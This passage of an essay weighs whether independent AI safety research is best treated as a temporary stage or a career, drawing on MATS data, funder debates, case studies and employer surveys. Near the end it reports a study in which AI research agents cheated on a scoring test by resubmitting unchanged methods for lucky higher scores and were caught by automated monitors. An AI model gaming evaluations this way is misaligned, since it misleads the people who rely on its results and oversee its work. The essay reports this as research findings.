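| 8 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) |
| Total | 69 of 116 (59%) | 134 of 179 (75%) |

The fellows who stayed longer published more often in all four cohorts. The extra time probably helped some of them finish a paper, but MATS extends only fellows whose mentors endorse them and whose projects pass a review. Projects that pass are presumably closer to publication. Some fellows may also have left early for jobs that don't involve publishing. MATS surveyed 16 people from its spring 2024 extension and followed up with 18 about five months later, but all of them had received the extension, so the surveys can't separate its effect from the effect of selection.

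Later cohorts have also had less time to publish. About six months after the programme, 12 of the 87 fellows in cohort 9 had published, compared with most of cohort 6 after about two years. Judging a one-year grant on the day it ends has the same problem.

The evidence on structure is even weaker. MATS and Refine both had mentors, but MATS placed most fellows in a mentor's area of research, while Refine asked people to find their own. MATS alumni have published far more, but that may simply be because following an established agenda is easier. Nobody has randomly assigned similar researchers to the two programmes.

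### Applicants near the funding line

A funder can learn something about the effect of its grants, without changing whom it supports, by comparing applicants who only just succeeded with those who only just failed. The two groups should be nearly equally deserving, so a sudden difference in their later careers probably comes from the grant. *The effects of an early career international mobility grant on scientific performance* made this comparison using the Dutch Research Council's ranking of proposals. It measured whether applicants left academia, how much they published, how often their work was cited and how many co-authors they had.

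The method needs a clear cut-off and many people close to it. For MATS, comparing the last people to receive offers with the 63 or so on the waiting list would work better than using the apparent cut-off for the final stage. In the summer 2026 round, a language model scored applicants against set criteria and roughly the top 600 reached that stage, but people just above the line almost never get an offer, so they would be little different from those just below it. The waiting-list comparison would estimate the effect of the whole programme on borderline applicants, but not the separate effects of the mentor, the peers and the money.

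### A trial of advisers and peer groups

To separate the effects of these kinds of support, a funder would have to assign them at random. It would first choose its grantees in the usual way, taking only people with a twelve-month grant and no supervisor. It would then toss one coin to decide whether each person gets an adviser and another to decide whether they join a peer group. About a quarter would get both, a quarter neither, and the rest one or the other. Because the assignment is random, strong researchers should be spread about evenly across the four groups.

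Advisers would spend half an hour a week with each grantee, read the plan before work begins and look at the data before any write-up. Peer groups would have four members and meet every week. After eighteen months, two experienced readers would score each person's work without knowing what support the person had received. They would read code, notes and negative results as well as papers, and judge whether the work answers a worthwhile question and its claims are correct. Sempere's experience shows why the funder should collect this material from everyone rather than rely on searching for it.

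For a comparison of two equal groups, the usual formula for the number of people in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the difference to detect, in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With d = 0.4, the average effect that Harkin and colleagues found for monitoring progress, n is 98.

Several complications change this number. The sizes assumed for them here are guesses that a pilot study should check.

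- People who share an adviser or a peer group will tend to do similarly well or badly. With four people to each and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the trial needs 30% more people, or about 127.
- If the readers also score everyone's plan at the start, and those scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the final ones, the trial needs a quarter fewer, or about 96.
- If one person in ten drops out, the number rises to about 106.

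Rounding up to 108 gives a trial of 216 people, with 54 in each of the four groups. Both comparisons can use all 216 people, because 108 have an adviser and 108 do not, and the same is true of peer groups. This works as long as having an adviser doesn't greatly change how much a peer group helps, which the trial would be too small to measure well.

BlueDot's 84 career transition grantees would not be enough, so several funders would have to take part or recruit for two or three years. The weekly advice would cost about $560,000 at $200 an hour. Scoring would add about $86,000 if each reader spent two hours on each person at $100 an hour. Together, these costs are 5% of the roughly $13 million that the funders would already be paying in $60,000 grants. A commenter on *Review of past grants* thought it would be reasonable to spend 2% to 8% of the LTFF's budget on evaluation.

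A third randomisation could determine who gets eighteen months of funding instead of twelve. This would need no more participants, but it would cost another $3.2 million, and the readers would have to wait until at least the end of the second year. Even that might be too early, since the Howard Hughes investigators took four or five years to outperform their comparison group.

Some grantees who lose the toss will find an adviser anyway, and funders should not forbid it. Funders should still compare the groups as the toss assigned them, because those who look for an adviser may be the most determined. If a quarter of the group without an adviser found an equally good one, a true effect of 0.4 would appear as 0.3, and the trial would need about 384 people to detect it.

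A trial of this size could show whether support improves ordinary projects, but not whether it produces more of the rare successes that funders like the LTFF rely on. If an adviser doubled the chance of a major result from 5% to 10%, the trial would need about 430 people with an adviser and 430 without to detect this, before allowing for dropouts.

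## Whether independent research is a temporary stage or a career

Better support might make a year of working alone more productive, but it doesn't settle how many such years a researcher should plan. In 2022 Hobbhahn described an apparent paradox that seems to leave almost no room for independent research:

- Good independent work requires the ability to set an agenda, basic research skills, self-discipline and a way to correct one's own mistakes. Institutions often want to hire people who have these skills.
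- People who lack them are unlikely to produce good work alone, unless they have a mentor or exceptional talent.

If both premises hold, skilled researchers should take jobs and unskilled ones should find a teacher. Hobbhahn rejects this conclusion, and most of the cases where he recommends independence involve skilled people with no suitable job to take.

### Skilled people without a suitable job

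Some people, like Byrnes, won't move to another city for a job. This is less of an obstacle when employers accept remote staff. Arcadia Impact maintains a collection of AI tests for the British government's AI Security Institute. Jay Bailey, who leads the technical side from Australia, says Arcadia has used remote contractors as developers.

Other independent researchers have an agenda that no institution pursues. An employer may want them only if they drop it, so being employable doesn't help them do the work they care about. Hobbhahn thinks they should eventually start mentoring others, because an agenda good enough to win funding probably deserves more than one researcher. Even these researchers may therefore end up in a group or an organisation.

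The most common objection to the premise that institutions would hire skilled people is that there are too few posts. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 100 people apply for four posts, 20 of them could do the job well, and the employer picks four of those 20. Of the 96 people rejected, 16 could have done the job well. A rejection therefore lowers the probability that an applicant is good enough only from 20% to about 17%, which is almost no reason to give up.

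The premise about unskilled people is harder to answer. People who work independently because they can't move or can't find a vacancy may still lack the skills to do research. Möhn, who left the field in 2020, had both problems as well as gaps in his training. But the premise is about the quality of the results, and someone can learn a lot from a year of producing poor work alone, provided that they don't need the work to pay next year's rent.

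### The exchange in the LTFF's question thread

In December 2020 the Long-Term Future Fund invited questions from the public. One participant had noticed few repeat grants to individuals and worried that grantees would return to safer work at universities and established organisations when their money ran out.

Adam Gleave, one of the fund's managers, replied that most grants to individuals paid for a career change or a single project, so he did not expect most to be renewed. He saw grants as a way to help people whom employers consider risky. Firing someone damages morale and a trial period takes up a supervisor's time, so employers avoid applicants who might turn out very good or very bad. After a funded period of independent work, such applicants have more to show employers. But Gleave thought it hard to do great work independently for long. Before funding long-term independent work, he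 wanted a compelling case that no organisation would suit the applicant.

Another participant objected that entry-level jobs in AI safety were too scarce for rejection to mean much. Asya Bergal, another manager, agreed and gave this as one of her reasons for funding independent work. Gleave largely agreed too, and recalled extremely talented people failing to get places on doctoral programmes. He was happy to fund independent work as a bridge to a job, but he would rather help organisations grow faster than see a large fraction of researchers stay independent. He said he might change his mind if independent researchers formed flourishing communities.

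Linda Linsefors, who defended independent research in the thread, answered that the founders of the existing AI safety organisations were already a proof of concept, since they had no AI safety mentors and less support than independent researchers had in 2020. She described an organisation as a "crystalized collaboration" of people who had previously been independent. She also thought it was healthy for a minority of researchers to stay away from the pressures of academia and well-known companies.

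The founders show that people can begin alignment research without an alignment mentor, but their success, like Einstein's, doesn't show how often this works. Someone without an alignment mentor may also have learned to do research from a supervisor in another subject, as Turner did. The founders later built organisations instead of staying independent, which fits better with Gleave's view that independence is a stage than with the view that it is a career.

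Gleave's condition about communities has been only partly met. Researchers have more shared offices than they did in 2020, but most hubs mainly house employees, and several peer groups meant for people working alone have become less active.

### Mentors and unsettled methods

In *AGI safety career advice* (2023), alignment researcher Richard Ngo says that alignment is short of mentors and that people with little research experience should make finding the best possible mentor their main priority. He says the mentor need not work on alignment, since most of the best mentors don't, but should be excited about supervising a project relevant to it. Ngo accepts that people occasionally do great work without a mentor, and he advises anyone attempting this to choose research where experiments quickly show whether an idea works.

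In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, Wentworth argues that alignment has no agreed methods or even an agreed way to describe its central problems. He sees finding the right description as part of the job, and thinks people who aren't committed to existing agendas are well placed to do it. If he is right, a mentor may teach a student to see the problem in a way that has already failed.

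This freedom has drawbacks. Wentworth compares alignment to optics before Newton, when every writer had to rebuild the subject from its foundations. To get funding and useful criticism, an independent researcher has to explain the choice of problem, the tools and the expected results to readers who share none of them. Wentworth also warns that people who try to take a new direction usually end up taking the most obvious one. He recommends bringing in knowledge that others in the field lack, as he did with systems biology and economics.

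Ngo and Wentworth are partly advising different people. Ngo has in mind students and others early in their careers, whereas Wentworth assumes readers already have roughly graduate-level technical skills, with or without the degree. But they also disagree about what counts as progress. Ngo tells junior researchers to assume conceptual work is useless until they have turned it into code or theorems, and he lists Wentworth's agenda among those that newcomers overrate.

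Ngo's advice to seek quick feedback would steer people without mentors away from the slow, conceptual problems that Wentworth most wants independent researchers to work on. His advice is still safer for beginners, who can't yet tell a deep problem from a confused one. The researcher with the classifier for false statements can find out in weeks that it fails on new subjects, while someone trying to redefine agency might need years to find a comparable mistake. Wentworth's argument is therefore a good reason for experienced people to work independently, but it does little to justify skipping training.

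### Five attempts to enter the field

The five people below started with different advantages, and one of them was looking for a policy job and not for research funding.

| Person | How they began | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wentworth | Left a data science job in late 2018 and won a first grant in late 2019 | Still seeking grants; a funder withdrew one recommendation in October |
| Byrnes | Studied alignment as a hobby from 2019, beside a full-time job | Research fellow at Astera |
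| Altair | Took an introductory course in 2022 and kept working on his final project | Leads a small research group |
| Bailey | Left software engineering, joined MATS and then took a six-month grant | Head of technology and standards at Arcadia Impact |
| A former software developer in Canada | Took a master's degree to work on AI policy | Stopped applying after about a year without an interview |

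Byrnes had the most gradual start. In March 2019 he hoped only to become able to write helpful comments on other people's posts. He gave a talk for beginners, then published some original ideas that turned out to be bad. He wrote about different ideas in his spare time for about a year before he sought funding for full-time work. The LTFF rejected him but told him exactly what was missing from his application. Someone passed the application on, and another funder made him an offer a few months later.

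His salary let him be wrong for a year without running out of money, though combining the hobby with a job and children exhausted him. His later support has also let him take on harder work. In *My AGI safety research*, he says that in 2025 he turned from neuroscience, where answers came quickly, to the technical problem of alignment, which felt like wading through waist-deep mud. He was still at Astera and publishing regularly in August 2026, according to his LessWrong profile.

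Altair spent much of 2022 trying to work out what optimisation is. He had chosen the question for a four-week course project, and at the end of the year he expected to need several more months. He had no mentor or research partner. People who heard his ideas did not find them fundamentally wrong, but nobody said they could use them. To keep himself working, he paid graduate students the minimum wage to sit beside him and do their own work, and spent about a fifth of the time talking through his problems with them. Dovetail, the research group he now leads, still describes him as an independent researcher, but he also helps run its fellowship, so he has the regular conversations about research that he lacked in 2022.

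Bailey found he was better suited to a job. He first applied to many MATS mentors because he wanted to get in, then spent part of the programme improving his mathematics although his strength was engineering. Back home in Australia, he studied how to interpret the inner workings of AI models and applied to MATS again, but gave up partway through the two-week trial project. He had by then accepted six months' funding to do the same kind of research with Joseph Bloom.

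They made it work by giving Bailey the engineering tasks that Bloom had put off. As an illustration, Bailey guessed that Bloom might be five times as productive as him at research and twice as productive at engineering. On those figures, a week of Bailey's engineering would save Bloom half a week, enough time for Bloom to do research that would take Bailey two and a half weeks. Someone working alone on a separate grant could not have traded work in this way. Bailey joined the British government's new AI safety team around the end of 2023 and stayed for eighteen months before moving to Arcadia Impact, according to his forum profile.

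The developer in Canada had a first-class degree in philosophy from Oxford and five years' experience in software. During the master's degree, they wrote a thesis on how states should prepare for AI crises, sent a senior official summaries of safety research and completed a government internship. Officials and doctoral students said the developer sounded highly qualified. The developer then applied for every government technology policy job they could find, and to companies connected with a major international report on AI safety, but got no interviews. They now think they should have checked how many such jobs existed in Canada and worked out how to get interviews.

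Wentworth, Byrnes, Altair and Bailey all stayed in the field, and none of them kept working entirely alone. Wentworth supervised many MATS participants, Byrnes has a coworker, Altair has a group and Bailey has an employer. Because all four stayed, their cases can't show how often others succeed, but they suggest that people who have long careers outside established organisations usually end up working with colleagues.

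### What employers look for

Two recent surveys help show how useful independent work is to someone who wants a job. In one, Conor Barnes and Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, heard from 38 people who run AI safety organisations. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports that respondents strongly urged applicants to publish their work, because it shows skill and initiative. An independent researcher can do this without anyone's permission.

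Employers had most trouble finding people who could be excellent chiefs of staff, had policy experience, spoke Mandarin, or were European citizens who understood AI. A year of solo technical research provides none of these. Several leaders said a short course or fellowship could be enough for people who already had a useful skill, except for jobs in technical AI research.

MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that organisations lacked senior people to supervise juniors, so they preferred researchers who could set their own agenda and work with little guidance. This supports Hobbhahn's premise that employers want the same skills that make a good independent researcher.

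However, employers may not recognise those skills in a stranger. The interviewees trusted direct experience of working with someone, or a reference from a colleague whose standards they knew, more than credentials, interviews or even publications. Some also said that three-month fellowships were too short to distinguish researchers who can work independently from those who do well only under close supervision. A year of working alone is long enough to show the difference, but only if somebody observes the work. An independent researcher who wants a job should therefore spend part of the year on a project with an experienced person, even if the project is less original.

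Both surveys have limits. MATS calls its report a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study, and it runs the kind of fellowship that its interviewees recommend. When a reader asked whether the forecasts in its 2024 report had come true, the author said that MATS had not specifically checked. The Barnes survey covered leaders chosen for their prominence, and neither survey tracked which applicants organisations hired. If such figures existed, the developer in Canada might have become discouraged sooner or applied elsewhere.

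### Research agents as staff for one person

AI agents can now write code, run experiments and draft papers, so a person working alone has access to much of the labour that once required a team. To test how far this goes, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished, human-written papers submitted to a leading AI conference. For each question, they gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of model credit and additional computing for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

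The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments and checks. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had planned to explore for about 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours, often after tests too small to justify that decision, and finished with more than half of their model credit unspent.

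Researchers without supervisors describe similar failures. The agents asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and their own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance. So the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats, much as a grantee cuts down a project until something can be published. A lone researcher who delegates a whole project to such an agent gets more work done but still has nobody to point out that the project has gone wrong.

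The AI reviews were better than the agents' use of them. They listed many of the faults that the human experts found most serious, such as hand-picked test material, but mixed them in with numerous minor complaints. An independent researcher could benefit from such a list by deciding which faults matter most. The experiment can't show whether an AI reviewer would recognise a good paper, because both papers were bad.

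Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers in five runs. Two of the runs were pilots, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work. A run with a different model and software had similar problems. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some.

AI agents do much better when they can measure success. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had teams of five agents look for ways to train small AI models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. For up to two days, an agent could propose a training method, try it for about 30 minutes on one processor, see the score and try again. Twenty-eight human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each had up to eight hours to devise a method. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the behaviours. The agents'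 best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans could not see a score and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it includes some luck. Even so, the agents were much cheaper, not counting the processors. Five agents at about $4 an hour each cost about $130 for 6.4 hours, while a researcher paid $150 an hour costs $1,200 for eight hours. In a separate test, agents that began with a human's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

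An independent researcher who planned to spend a year improving scores on public tests should reconsider, because anyone with a small budget can now have agents do much of that work. Designing a trustworthy test is a better use of the year. When Chen and colleagues let agents improve their score on only one test, the gains did not carry over to others. In the classifier project, agents that tried 150 methods on sentences in which "not" gives away the answer would get very good at detecting that word.

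Agents can also exploit a test deliberately. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of the 39, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. The researchers caught the cheating with automated monitors that read the agents' work. A solo researcher would have to set up such monitors too.

Much alignment research can't be scored reliably. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that in such work AI agents may produce convincing results with errors that neither humans nor other agents notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. A researcher working alone is especially exposed to this because they have no colleague who might doubt a result that looks finished.

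Agents therefore probably make independence easier for experienced researchers and riskier for beginners. MATS's interviewees said senior engineers notice and correct badly designed AI-written code, while junior ones often accept it. They expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years, and judgement about what to study to become more valuable. Beginners can still learn faster by having agents run experiments, as long as they predict each result beforehand and find out why any wrong predictions failed. But judgement is hard to learn alone, so the argument for starting under a supervisor is stronger than it was when Hobbhahn wrote.

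### When to continue, join an organisation or stop

For most people, independent research is better as a temporary stage. It can be a career for someone with proven skill, an agenda that no organisation would support, and people who regularly critique their work.

A researcher has good reason to continue if someone competent has acted on the work, for example by building on a result, changing their own plans or asking to join. Praise is much weaker evidence, as the compliments given to the developer in Canada show. Theoretical work may need more than a year to attract such interest. Until then, the researcher should at least be able to name a mistake that a critic found and explain how the work changed. Gleave's test for renewing a grant is also useful. He wanted to see strong progress and for independence to still be the best option for that person.

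An offer from a team that works on a problem the researcher already cares about is usually worth accepting, particularly early in a career. The researcher gains a supervisor and a reference, and can return to independent work later with training and contacts that make it easier. Moving from independent work to a job is harder, because employers rely so much on people they have worked with. Bailey's experience also suggests that someone who repeatedly does their best work on other people's projects should look for a job that consists of such work. A researcher who could not continue their own agenda in the job has a reason to decline, but should first ask the employer whether they could.

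Deciding when to stop is harder because refusals are such weak evidence of poor fit. When the LTFF was funding 30% of applications, an applicant with average chances would have been refused twice in a row about half the time (0.7² = 0.49). At the odds of the grantmaking.ai round, which funded under 6% of projects, that figure would have been almost 90%. The reasons for a refusal are more informative. Byrnes received specific advice and started to act on it. If several informed people name the same weakness and a serious attempt to fix it changes nothing, that is evidence about the researcher's fit for the work.

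Bailey had decided to leave the field if he could not get a job and two funders rejected him. Two rejections are too few to judge anyone's ability at today's acceptance rates, but a rule like his limits how much time and money a person can lose. It is reasonable to stop because savings have run out or the search has become too draining, however good the research is. People who stop applying for grants can also stay involved in the field by returning to paid work and writing in their spare time, as Byrnes did before he had funding.
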